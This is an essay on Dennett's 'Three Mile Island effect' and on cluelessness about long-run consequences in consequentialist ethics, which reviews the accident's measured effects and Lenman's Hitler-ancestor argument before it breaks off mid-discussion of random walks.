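# Dennett's Three Mile Island effect and the incalculability of long-run consequences

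## Dennett's argument from Three Mile Island

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave the name "Three Mile Island effect" to our inability to say whether an event is good or bad overall, because its consequences keep branching. The name comes from a March 1979 accident at a nuclear power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. Dennett asked whether it was good or bad that the meltdown happened, and answered that nobody can yet say. He used the example against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Consequentialism seems to require adding up all the consequences of an act, and Dennett argued that no workable procedure could do this. Later philosophers have discussed closely related problems under the name "cluelessness".

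Dennett published the argument in two main versions. The first takes up about a page of *The Moral First Aid Manual*, a Tanner Lecture he gave at the University of Michigan in November 1986 and published in 1988. He rewrote that page for chapter 17 of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995, pp. 498–499). Dennett says the lecture revises and expands several talks from 1986, including one he had published that summer in the journal *Daedalus* as *Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance*.

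*Consequentialism* (2020), an entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, explains that consequentialists treat the overall goodness of results as the most basic moral consideration in judging acts, rules and social institutions. The best-known version is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for acts is that an act is right if and only if it results in a greater total good minus total bad for everyone than any other act available to the agent.

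Nobody knows in advance exactly what an act will lead to, so a person who wants to choose by this standard usually calculates expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A bet that wins 100 with probability 0.2 and loses 10 with probability 0.8 has an expected value of 20 − 8 = 12. The calculation requires both the size of each outcome's value and its sign, positive or negative, and Dennett's example concerns the sign.

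### Mill's almanac

An old objection to utilitarianism is that people have no time to calculate how their actions will affect the general happiness before they act. Mill answered it in *Utilitarianism* (1861) by comparing moral rules to the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables that gives sailors the positions of the sun, moon, planets and brighter stars for any second of the year ahead. Astronomers have already done the calculations, so sailors do not have to do them at sea. Mill held that people likewise set out in life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. Everyday moral rules draw on the experience of many lifetimes, and utilitarian theory justifies them.

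Dennett complains that ethics has no such book. Astronomers derived their tables from a theory that practically everyone accepted, and almost any sailor could use the result. No utilitarian has derived the rule against breaking promises, or any other everyday rule, from a full calculation of effects on happiness. Dennett thinks the political scientist Robert Axelrod came closest with his 1984 work on Tit for Tat, the rule of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Axelrod could prove that the rule does well only under certain conditions. For instance, the players must have enough future dealings at stake, and reasonable people could disagree indefinitely about how much is enough.

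In the lecture, though not in the book, Dennett offers weather forecasting as a better comparison. Forecasters at the time divided the atmosphere over North America into roughly 100,000 cells, each about thirty miles across and ten thousand feet high, and recorded fewer than a dozen quantities for each. They understood fairly well how neighbouring cells affect one another, but the computation strained the largest supercomputers, and a forecast for the next day is useless if it takes thirty-six hours. Dennett then imagines a weather bureau with a proven forecasting program that takes a month to calculate tomorrow's weather. The staff show visitors the computers, but they produce the daily forecast by looking over the maps, consulting their aching joints and a few sayings about red skies, and taking a vote. He thinks that moral rules of thumb have about as much to do with utilitarian theory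 as those forecasts do with the program. Ethics is even worse off than the bureau, since meteorologists at least agree on their background theory. Dennett describes the moral almanac that people really use as closer to *The Old Farmer's Almanac*, an unsystematic collection of sayings, precepts and bits of taboo.

Mill has a partial answer, which is that a rule can earn trust from experience even if nobody has derived it from a theory. Dennett's imaginary forecasters have a pretty good record, but they know this because they find out each day whether the last forecast was right. Mill's appeal to experience needs a similar way to tell afterwards whether an act turned out well, and the Three Mile Island example casts doubt on whether we have one.

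### The sign of a meltdown

Dennett asks his reader to imagine planning a course of action that leads, with probability *p*, to a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island. To find the plan's expected value, the planner has to assign a value to the meltdown and multiply it by *p*. Dennett argues that we do not know whether the meltdown is something to avoid or to foster, even though most people would assign it a large negative value.

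An invented example shows how the planner's decision can depend on whether a meltdown would be good or bad overall. Suppose that a plan brings 10 units of benefit and carries a 1% risk of a meltdown, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the meltdown is worth −5,000, the expected value of the plan is 10 + 0.01 × (−5,000) = −40, and the planner should drop it. If the meltdown is worth +5,000, the expected value is 10 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 60, and the planner should go ahead. Uncertainty about size alone would matter much less. A planner who knew that the meltdown was bad, but could only place its value somewhere between −2,000 and −8,000, would get expected values from −10 to −70 and should drop the plan in every case. The sign would also stop mattering if the risk were below 0.2%, because a meltdown worth −5,000 or +5,000 would then change the sum by less than 10, and the plan's expected value would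 stay above 0.

In the lecture, Dennett doesn't explain how a meltdown could have been a good thing. In a footnote to the book, he says the accident may have been the near-catastrophe that alerted people and turned them away from much worse accidents, "Chernobyls, for instance". He adds that many people must have been hoping for such an event, and that the reasoning that led Jane Fonda to create *The China Syndrome*, a film about a fictional near-catastrophe at a nuclear plant, might have led someone in a different position to create a real one.

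This depends on what would have happened if the accident had not occurred. Dennett offers it as a possibility and gives no evidence that the alarm worked. The alarm did not prevent the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, so any credit would have to be for preventing other accidents.

The footnote is the largest of several differences between the two versions. Dennett had already asked in the lecture whether the effect is strongly negative or strongly positive. In the book he adds a parenthesis to clarify that we cannot even determine whether the value is positive or negative, so the trouble is not that our measurements lack precision. He also weakens his conclusion a little. In 1986 he held that the effects of our actions are "bound to be incalculable" unless we place arbitrary limits on them. In 1995 he called it "unlikely in the extreme" that there could be a feasible algorithm for the whole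 calculation, meaning a step-by-step procedure short enough to carry out.

In the book, Dennett adds that the accident happened in 1980. It happened in March 1979, the date MIT News gives in a report on a seminar by the nuclear engineer Andrew Kadak, but the error doesn't affect Dennett's argument. Kadak asked in his title whether Three Mile Island was a colossal failure or a colossal success. His question sounds like Dennett's but is narrower, since it concerns how well the plant's design and safety measures worked.

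### Looking ahead in chess

Dennett discusses a comparison with chess programs to show where it fails. These programs play well without playing out every possible game before they move, so one might reply to his argument that nobody needs to follow consequences to the end of time.

A chess program looks ahead through a branching tree of possible moves. Programmers measure the depth of the search in plies, where a ply is a single move by one player. The tree grows too fast for the program to follow every branch to the end of the game, so it drops unpromising branches, stops at some depth and scores the positions there. It then works backwards from those scores to choose its next move. Any stopping point can mislead. A line of play that wins a rook at ply 5 may look excellent until ply 7, when it becomes clear that the opponent sacrificed the rook to set up a checkmate. To reduce such errors,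 programmers use a principle of quiescence, which has the program search a few moves past any flurry of captures and score the position once the captures have stopped.

Dennett thinks real life lacks both of the things that make this work in chess. Checkmate is a definite result from which one can reason backwards to the true value of the moves that led to it, and life has no such result. Nor can we rely on waiting for things to quieten down. By the time of the book, Three Mile Island had been quiet for more than a decade, and Dennett held that we still had no idea whether to count it among the good things or the bad.

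A defender of the comparison could point out that chess programs seldom search as far as checkmate from the opening or middle of a game. They rely on rough scores, such as the worth of a rook. But those scores deserve trust because games end, so programmers can run thousands of them, see who wins and adjust the numbers. Someone who scores the state of the world ten years after an accident has no final outcome to check the score against. Dennett's remark about the quiet decade is less convincing. People had not settled the matter after sixteen years, but careful study might still have settled it, and he does not mention anyone who had tried.

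### Size, sign and time

The passage conflates three claims that could be true or false independently. One, about size, is that the full calculation has too many branches for anyone to carry out. Even a planner who knew every relevant law and fact would face this problem, though faster computers would ease it. Another, about sign, is that for some events we cannot tell whether the total is positive or negative. We lack the knowledge to tell, and a faster computer would not supply it. Ignorance of the sign also does not follow from the size of the calculation. A company may be unable to work out its exact profit for the year and still know that it made one.

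The remaining claim is that we might never learn whether the accident was good or bad overall, however long we waited. Dennett writes that it is "not clear that any particular long run would give us the answer". More exactly, let V(T) be the total value of everything the accident changed up to time T, compared with a world in which it did not happen. The claim is then that we know of no date after which V(T) always stays positive or always stays negative, so any verdict might need reversing later.

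This could happen in two ways. The total might keep crossing zero as new consequences arrive. Or it might settle on one side of zero, but we couldn't tell which because we never observe the world without the accident. Dennett does not choose between these possibilities. His chess comparison suggests the first, while his footnote about Chernobyls suggests the second.

The claims form a stronger objection together than any of them does alone. If the size of the sum were the only problem, a planner could calculate part of it and use the result as an approximation, provided the rest was unlikely to reverse it. But if the sign may change each time the planner looks further ahead, a partial sum has no known relation to the true total. This explains Dennett's phrase about arbitrary limits. A planner can stop counting after ten years or a hundred, but nothing in the consequences themselves makes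 either date the right one.

Dennett's support for the three claims is uneven. Hardly anyone disputes the claim about size, and Mill grants it in his reply. Dennett supports the claim about sign with a single example and a footnote, and even a perfect example would not show that most acts resemble a nuclear accident. He supports the claim about time almost entirely by analogy with chess.

### Advice that nobody can follow

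Dennett writes that consequentialism looks to many sceptics like the stock-market advice "Buy low and sell high", which is fine in principle but useless to anyone who tries to follow it. In the lecture he called that advice "classically vacuous". The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who commented on the lecture in Ann Arbor, objected that neither the market slogan nor its moral counterpart, "do more good than harm", is strictly vacuous, because both presuppose something about a person's ultimate goals. "Buy low and sell high", for example, would be bad advice for someone who wanted to lose money.

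Dennett agreed, in a footnote that he kept in the book, and added a further reason. In the comic opera *The Pirates of Penzance*, the Pirate King tells the hero always to do his duty "and chance the consequences". "Do more good than harm" competes with this advice, so it must have some content.

After this concession, Dennett objects only that consequentialism gives no decision procedure, meaning a method that a person can actually follow when choosing. His argument leaves open that consequentialism may well give a criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes an act right. Consequentialists have built much of their defence on this distinction.

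Dennett also does not think that the difficulty favours Kantians, the main rivals of consequentialists. Kantians have often charged that utilitarianism is impractical, and he credits Onora O'Neill with an especially clear version of the charge. In her example, two utilitarians, Garrett Hardin and Peter Singer, had the same information about famine and reached opposite conclusions. Hardin wanted drastic steps to prevent short-sighted efforts to feed the victims, while Singer wanted drastic steps to feed them. They disagreed about whether the value of feeding the victims was positive or negative, a question of great practical importance.

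Kant's Categorical Imperative is also hard to apply. It tells people to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that they could will to become a universal law. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend so they can help at a road accident might be acting on "break promises when it suits you" or on "break small promises to save lives", and the test gives very different results for the two. Dennett thinks there are endless candidate maxims and no clear way to choose which one to test. He concludes that nobody has made any remotely compelling system of ethics computable, even indirectly, for real moral problems.

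### Deciding without the sum

Dennett turns from calculation to how people with limited time actually decide. In his main example, which is deliberately ordinary, a philosophy department has to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. By the deadline it has 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier. Reading them all properly would stop the department from teaching and use up the fund that pays for the award.

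Dennett found that colleagues and students who thought about the problem tended towards the same kind of solution. They would screen candidates by a few easily checked criteria, such as average grades or even the weight of the dossier, use a lottery to reduce the rest to fifty or a hundred finalists, and have a committee read those dossiers and vote. This procedure will almost certainly miss the best candidate, and some of the losers could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner. The department may still be right to feel that it could not have made a better decision at the time.

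The economist Herbert Simon called this pattern satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Dennett thinks it happens at every level. The chairman of the department meeting satisfices when he ignores some raised hands, and so does a member who decides, after a moment's doubt, to stop pressing a point. Dennett holds that even the natural selection that produced creatures who decide this way resulted in designs that were good enough, not the best possible.

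The fellowship example, though, leaves out the hardest part of the meltdown case, which is telling whether the event counts as good or bad. The department knows what it wants, already has all the evidence, and can be fairly confident that good grades count in a candidate's favour. Its only problem is the size of the task. Dennett considers what to do when no quick criterion can be trusted, and recommends skipping the first cut and holding the lottery among all the candidates. He does not say what a planner should do when they cannot tell whether a meltdown counts as good or bad.

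Satisficing also requires a way to stop deliberating. Dennett pictures both a committee and a single mind as a group of clever specialists who can always ask for one more reason. They need what he calls "conversation-stoppers", considerations that appeal to reason but discourage further reasoning. His examples include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". He also lists "But that would do more harm than good", the consequentialist thought he had compared to useless stock-market advice. It is useful here because it ends a discussion, whether or not anyone has calculated the consequences. None of these considerations would withstand unlimited questioning, and Dennett does not want to make any of them permanently immune to it. Bentham dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts", but Dennett suggests that talk of rights may be good nonsense because the stilts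 keep it above the argument long enough to be useful.

Dennett borrows a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to show that more reflection can make things worse. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is obviously best until people start to wonder whether everyone else finds it obvious. If each of the other nineteen has an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is only about 38%. Holding back is then worth about $377 on average, which still beats $100, but each player can work out that the others have done the same calculation and become more nervous. If each of the others' chance of holding back falls below about 89%, pushing pays more on average. A group that followed a rule against pushing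 without questioning it would collect the full amount.

Dennett defends rules on the grounds that they work somewhat, while having none does not work at all. That is itself a judgement about consequences, and anyone who makes it needs a way to tell good results from bad without following them forever. Solymosi (2012), in *Three Tools for Moral First Aid*, finds that Dennett's account lacks an adequate ideal for measuring moral success, and proposes using the American pragmatist John Dewey's ideal of democracy.

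## What the Three Mile Island accident led to

Dennett thought that after a quiet decade, people were no closer to knowing whether the meltdown was good or bad. Much of the best evidence is newer than his argument, including long-term cancer studies and an economist's work on the coal that replaced nuclear power. With this evidence, it is fairly clear whether many of the separate effects were good or bad. The overall effect is still unclear, because it depends on how many accidents the United States would have had, and how many reactors it would have built, without the meltdown.

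### The accident and the radiation

The accident happened in Unit 2, one of Three Mile Island's two reactors. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the core, where the nuclear fuel is held. The reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay kept heating the core. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, the control room instruments showed the valve as closed. The operators did not realise that they were losing cooling water. Misled by other readings, they cut back the emergency water supply, and the core overheated.

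About half of the core melted, though nobody knew this at the time. Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982 and saw rubble, but they found strong evidence of melting only in 1985, according to J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004). Neither the steel vessel around the core nor the containment building failed. Up to 13 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of chemically inert gases escaped. The core also held about 64 million curies of iodine-131, which is far more hazardous, but less than 20 curies of it escaped. Most of the rest had dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces inside the plant.

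The NRC estimates that about 2 million people received an average dose of 1 millirem above the natural background. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and the natural background in the area is 100 to 125 millirem a year. The highest dose to anyone at the edge of the site would have been under 100 millirem. In May 1979, a team from three federal agencies projected about one additional cancer death among everyone within fifty miles. Critics gave higher figures. Paul Milvey of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine suggested as many as fifty deaths over 25 years, and the chemist Chauncey Kepford, who represented an antinuclear group, spoke of hundreds or even thousands. Kepford argued that the worst exposures were more than fifteen miles from the plant, beyond the ground instruments. The NRC replied that helicopters had tracked the radiation further out and found that it decreased with distance.

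Most of the health studies that Walker reviews support the low estimates. In a study published in 1990, Maureen Hatch and colleagues at Columbia University examined hospital records from within ten miles of the plant for 1975 to 1985. They found a small rise in cancers in 1982, but no correlation with radiation exposure. Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data in 1997 and concluded that the accident had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. This implied that much more radiation had escaped than anyone had reported, and Hatch's team rejected it. Evelyn Talbott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles. By 1998, the number of cancer deaths was almost exactly the number expected without an accident. There was a slight excess among people with higher estimated doses, which may have been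 chance.

Datesman (2020), in *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry*, defends dose estimates far above the official ones. In 1994 and 1995, as part of a lawsuit, Russian researchers tested the chromosomes of 29 residents who had reported symptoms consistent with radiation poisoning at the time of the accident. For six of them, the researchers also counted translocations, a lasting kind of damage in which chromosomes swap pieces. The counts implied doses of 600 to 900 millisieverts, at least 600 times the official maximum (1 millisievert is 100 millirem). Datesman accepts the official gamma ray measurements, but argues that people also absorbed radioactive xenon and that standard theory underestimates the damage it does inside the body.

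Datesman acknowledges several weaknesses in the tests. The researchers did not record whether they adjusted for age, and they had no Pennsylvanian control group for the translocation counts. The tests also covered only six people, selected from a group with symptoms, so they cannot show how many others received such doses, whereas Talbott's study covered most of the people living nearby. The dispute affects the size of the harm more than its sign, because radiation from the accident either did no measurable harm or did some.

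The accident also did undisputed harm. Fewer than half of the 663,500 people in the area left their homes, and 98% of those who did returned within three weeks, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*. Many residents suffered severe anxiety, and psychiatrists near the plant had more patients than they could easily handle. Removing the fuel and cleaning up Unit 2 took until 1990 and cost about $1 billion.

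### Safer reactors

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It concluded that the equipment faults would have caused only a minor incident if people had not made them worse. Operators had little training for such an emergency, alarms sounded all at once, and no instrument directly showed the water level in the core.

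The NRC responded with stricter licensing for senior operators, more training on simulators, clearer instruments and full-time inspectors at every operating plant. The electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which started work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. INPO rates each plant against common standards and pressures the executives of plants that do badly. In 1987, inspectors found that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the reactors, and INPO pressed the company's board until it replaced its top managers.

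Walker reports fewer emergency shutdowns, fewer safety system failures and lower radiation doses to workers after the mid-1980s. American reactors produced 50–60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all the time in the 1970s, and about 70% a decade later. This percentage is called the capacity factor.

The new rules and INPO were direct responses to the accident. Its link to the measured gains is less certain, because operators would have learned from experience anyway and Chernobyl gave the industry another reason to improve after 1986. But there is good evidence that milder warnings would not have been enough. In 1977, a very similar sequence of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and an operator stopped it by closing a valve. That year, the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report explaining how water readings could mislead operators in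 this kind of emergency. Both the NRC and the company that designed the Three Mile Island reactors knew of the incident and had drafts of the report, but neither took effective action until a core had melted.

### Reactors never built

American utilities had cancelled 28 nuclear plants by early 1985, some of them almost finished, and no longer considered ordering new ones. The accident increased public opposition, and the NRC's new requirements raised the cost of plants under construction.

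However, the decline had begun about five years before the accident. In January 1974, the trade magazine *Nuclear Industry* ran an article headed "Another Peak Year", but by September it was reporting that companies continued to put off construction. Walker attributes the later cancellations to falling demand for electricity, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and sometimes very poor workmanship. The accident contributed to some of these causes, but it cannot account for all 28 cancellations. Without Three Mile Island, Chernobyl would still have turned many Americans against nuclear power. In a May 1986 poll, 78% opposed building more plants. But utilities might have had seven more years to finish reactors before opinion turned that sharply.

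Existing reactors began to run better, so building fewer new ones did not necessarily mean less nuclear electricity. In a country with 100 reactors of equal size, raising the capacity factor from 55% to 70% would add as much electricity as 21 extra reactors running at 70%. If the accident caused half of that improvement and a quarter of the 28 cancellations, it added the equivalent of about 11 reactors and removed 7. If it caused a quarter of the improvement and half of the cancellations, it added about 5 and removed 14. These shares are invented, and the calculation leaves out reactors that utilities might have ordered later. But it shows that the accident could have either raised or lowered the country's total nuclear output, with the opposite effect on the coal burned in its place.

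### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

The effect of coal is much easier to see at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility that ran the country's largest electric power system in 1985. That year, it shut down all five reactors at its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants. In *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (2014), the economist Edson Severnini used the shutdown to study what happens when coal replaces nuclear power. He published the final version in *Nature Energy* in April 2017.

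The TVA was well suited to the study because it generated its own power from reactors, dams and coal plants on a single grid. A drought prevented the dams from making up the lost nuclear output. Severnini found that coal replaced nuclear power roughly one for one. The increase was uneven across coal plants. The Paradise plant in Kentucky raised its output by about 27% and replaced about a quarter of the missing nuclear energy, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

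Severnini sorted counties with coal plants into four groups, by whether the plants' extra output was high, medium, low or negligible. He compared the change in birth weight between babies born in the eighteen months before the shutdown and those born in the eighteen months after, in each of the first three groups, with the change in the negligible group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected the whole region equally, such as better medical care. It assumes that birth weights in all four groups would have followed the same trend if the reactors had stayed open.

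Air monitors measured total suspended particles, the dust and soot floating in the air. The concentration rose from the 40s to the 50s in the high group and from the 30s to the 40s in the medium group, measured in micrograms per cubic metre. Both stayed below the federal annual limit of 75. Where the concentration passed 50, birth weight fell by about 134 grams, or 5.4%, and babies were born earlier. Severnini found no statistically significant effect below 50. The epidemiologist Beate Ritz, who did not work on the study, told Science News that the fall was comparable to the effect of a pregnant woman smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Other research has linked low birth weight to heart disease, lower IQ and lower earnings later in life.

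The comparison is persuasive because pollution and birth weight changed together near the most heavily used coal plants. Its main weakness is that the TVA had only eleven large coal plants to divide among four groups. If something else, such as the loss of a major employer, harmed pregnant women around one or two heavily used plants at the same time, the harm could be wrongly attributed to coal.

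Severnini argues that the lost birth weight counts as an effect of Three Mile Island, because the accident led the NRC to tighten its inspections. The link is strongest at Sequoyah. New NRC rules took effect in March 1985, and the TVA hired a contractor to check the plant before the inspectors arrived. The contractor concluded that the reactors might not shut down safely in an accident, so the TVA closed them from that August until November 1988.

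Browns Ferry had a longer record of trouble. The NRC found 652 violations there between 1981 and 1984 and imposed $413,000 in fines. In 1984, it ordered the TVA to carry out an improvement programme. The TVA stopped all three reactors in March 1985, after instruments measuring the water level in one of them malfunctioned, and the shutdown lasted about five years. A regulator as lenient as the NRC of 1978 might have let the plant keep running, but the TVA had so many problems that it might have had to close the plant even without the Three Mile Island accident. The accident probably made the shutdown more likely, earlier or longer, so it is partly responsible for the coal pollution, though nobody has a good way to measure how much.

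The same shutdown may also have prevented an accident at Sequoyah or Browns Ferry. Anyone who credits Three Mile Island with the benefits of stricter inspections therefore has to count the coal burned when inspections closed a plant.

### Accidents that did not happen

American reforms had little bearing on Chernobyl, although Dennett suggested that the Three Mile Island meltdown had warded off worse accidents. As Walker describes, the Soviet reactor could run out of control in a way that the physics of American commercial designs rules out, and it had no containment building able to withstand a severe accident. Chernobyl released about 7 million curies of iodine-131, compared with less than 20 at Three Mile Island. Thirty-one workers died within a short time, and doctors diagnosed about 1,800 cases of childhood thyroid cancer in the region during the 1990s.

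The reforms could more plausibly have prevented accidents in the United States, but those accidents might not have resembled Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island, half the core melted, but very little dangerous material escaped. Experts later judged that the containment building would probably have held even if the reactor vessel had failed. Another American meltdown might therefore have brought a second billion-dollar cleanup and wave of fear, but few deaths. This is uncertain because researchers never determined how close the vessel came to failing, and other plants have different designs.

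The lack of a worse American accident since 1979 is only modest evidence that the reforms worked. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had advised the Kemeny commission, predicted in 1984 that a severe accident would breach a containment building within a decade unless people were very lucky. None did. Suppose that 100 reactors run for 40 years, and that without reforms each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of a severe accident every year. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 40 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.3, and the chance of having none is about 26%. If reforms cut the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the expected number falls to 0.4 and the chance of having none rises to about 67%. With these invented figures, a clean record is about two and a half times as likely with the reforms as without them. Such a record should make people more confident that the reforms prevented something, but it cannot show how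 many accidents they prevented or how bad those accidents would have been.

### Where the list stops

The history of the undamaged Unit 1 shows how hard it is to decide where the accident's consequences end. The reactor was out of service for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC kept it closed until 1985, which was clearly an effect of the meltdown. Its owner closed it again in 2019. Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022), in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, attribute this second closure to cheap natural gas and electricity-market rules. The energy company Constellation now plans to reopen the reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the power to Microsoft. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the review ended in September with a finding of no significant impact. Constellation was still seeking an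 exemption and three licence amendments, and expected to restart the reactor in 2027.

The accident may have contributed to this plan by discouraging construction, which would make an old reactor more valuable. Demand from data centres matters much more, as Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) makes clear. But the reopened reactor could displace fossil fuels for decades, so even a small contribution counts, and a tally of the accident's consequences that ended in 1995 would have left it out.

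### Adding up the effects

The table leaves out such distant effects and lists the main ones that people have measured or argued about.

| Effect | Size | Sign | Link to the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | About one cancer death in the official projection; critics estimate far more | Negative or none | Direct, but the doses are in dispute |
| Distress, evacuation and cleanup | Cleanup cost about $1 billion | Negative | Direct |
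| Safer, more productive reactors | Fewer safety failures; capacity factor up from 50–60% to 70% | Positive | Strong for the reforms, weaker for the gains |
| Cancelled reactors | 28 plants by early 1985 | Negative if coal replaced them | Partial, since the decline began earlier |
| Coal burned during the TVA shutdown | Birth weight down about 134 grams in the worst-affected counties | Negative | Indirect and partial |
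| Severe accidents prevented | Unknown | Positive | Depends on what would have happened without the reforms |

Whether the meltdown did more good than harm depends mainly on the cancelled reactors and the prevented accidents. Suppose that, without the meltdown, American utilities would have finished ten more reactors and run all of them for decades without a serious accident. Then the reforms prevented no disaster, and the country burned coal that those reactors would have replaced. In that case the meltdown did more harm than good, unless the better performance of existing reactors made up for the extra coal.

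The total could instead be positive. Without the accident, high interest rates and weak demand might still have stopped the same reactors from being built, and poorly trained operators might have gone on to cause a much worse accident near a large city. In that case, the meltdown cost about $1 billion and caused a great deal of anxiety, but saved many lives.

The near miss at Davis-Besse makes it plausible that, without Three Mile Island, a similar accident would have happened at another plant a few years later and led to the same fear, reforms and cancellations. In that case, Three Mile Island mainly changed when these happened, and its net effect could be slightly good or slightly bad.

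Dennett was therefore right that nobody knows whether the accident did more good than harm, but waiting longer is unlikely to settle the question. Further research could improve the estimates of radiation doses or of the damage from coal, but researchers cannot observe which reactors would have been built, or which accidents would have happened, in the United States if the valve at Unit 2 had closed.

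## The rescued ancestor of Hitler: consequences nobody could foresee

People can at least name the main effects of Three Mile Island and argue about what would have happened without the accident. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman described an act whose most notorious effect nobody could have guessed for two thousand years.

In Lenman's example, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman called Angie, whom he finds hiding in a house that is about to burn. On a whim, he orders that she be spared, which looks like the only decent thing he did that day. But Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's millions of victims are also victims of Richard's mercy. By consequentialist standards, Lenman suggests, perhaps Richard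 should not have spared her. Some later retellings replace the bandit with a doctor.

Derek Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021) that about 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent connect Hitler to Angie's generation. That number has 31 digits, and far fewer people were alive, so the same ancestors must appear many times. Like Angie, most people of that time who had any twentieth-century descendants are ancestors of Hitler. By the same reasoning, Angie was probably an ancestor of many of the people who fought him. Hitler's crimes therefore do not settle whether sparing her did more harm than good.

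### Lenman's argument

A 2009 ethics handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, breaks the argument into nine steps. In shortened form, it runs:

1. An act that changes which people come to exist usually has enormous effects that nobody can trace, and so does an act that leads to one.
2. Many of the most serious acts are of this kind, and so are a great many that seem trivial.
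3. The foreseeable effects of such acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual effects.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.
6. Hitler changed which people came to exist when he started the Holocaust. If consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly.
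7. We can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

Lenman goes further than Dennett and concludes that consequentialism is false, because it would make a mystery of something everyone knows.

### How a short delay changes who is born

The claim about trivial acts rests on the biology of conception. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A tiny change in timing is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born.

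One short trip may not affect anyone who conceives a child that day. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that a slight shift in someone's day carries over into later days. If the shift lasts for one person's whole life, it will on average alter the timing of a conception.

The new child then does everything differently from the child who would otherwise have existed, including having children. Shiller says the number of changed people at least doubles each generation. At that rate, one changed child leads to about a thousand changed people after ten generations and a billion after thirty, and soon after that everyone is changed.

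The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that changing who is born can change history even if only a few individuals matter. The twentieth century would probably have gone very differently without Hitler, Lenin and Mao, and an act that changes who is born will sooner or later add or remove someone like them. Cowen is replying to the objection that different people would not necessarily make a different history. Tolstoy, for example, thought that even "great men" such as Napoleon had no effect on it.

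### Ripples on a pond

G. E. Moore saw the problem in 1903. He tentatively suggested that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act a person chooses, until the act makes only trifling differences. J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973, when he compared remote consequences to "the furthermost ripples on a pond".

Greaves's example is a strong reason to reject the comparison to ripples. Ripples shrink as the stone's energy spreads over more water, but each different child born as a result of the help can affect other people as much as the original helper could.

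Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea on the assumption that many events are truly matters of chance. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles it fairly, every card is still equally likely to end up on top. Two thousand years of chance events may have shuffled the effects of Richard's mercy in the same way. Sparing Angie made Hitler himself more likely, since he had to descend from her, but it may not have raised the chance of a twentieth-century dictator like him.

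Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. A player starts with one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The hundredth toss matches the starting coin's bias a little under 51% of the time.

Shiller also compares the number of possible futures with the number of levels of value they could have. On his rough assumptions, the total value of all future lives could take about 10³¹ different levels. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order led to a different future, one shuffle would open up about 10³⁶ possible futures for every level of value. Shiller argues that each of two acts leaves open something like a huge random sample of futures, and that large random samples from the same population look alike.

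This shows at most that two acts give similar chances of good and bad futures. The history that follows one act may still be much better or worse than the history that would have followed the other, and in a deterministic world the argument does not apply. The argument also covers only routine acts. The Three Mile Island accident led to rules and inspections that have lasted for decades, and Shiller sets aside this kind of persistent influence.

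### Effects that cancel out

Another reply is that the effects last, but the good and bad ones cancel out. Greaves answers this with the mathematics of random walks. Suppose that each unforeseen effect is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and let *S* be the sum of *n* such effects. The average value of *S* is 0, but its average distance from 0 is about √(2*n*/π), which is about 8 after 100 effects, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million.

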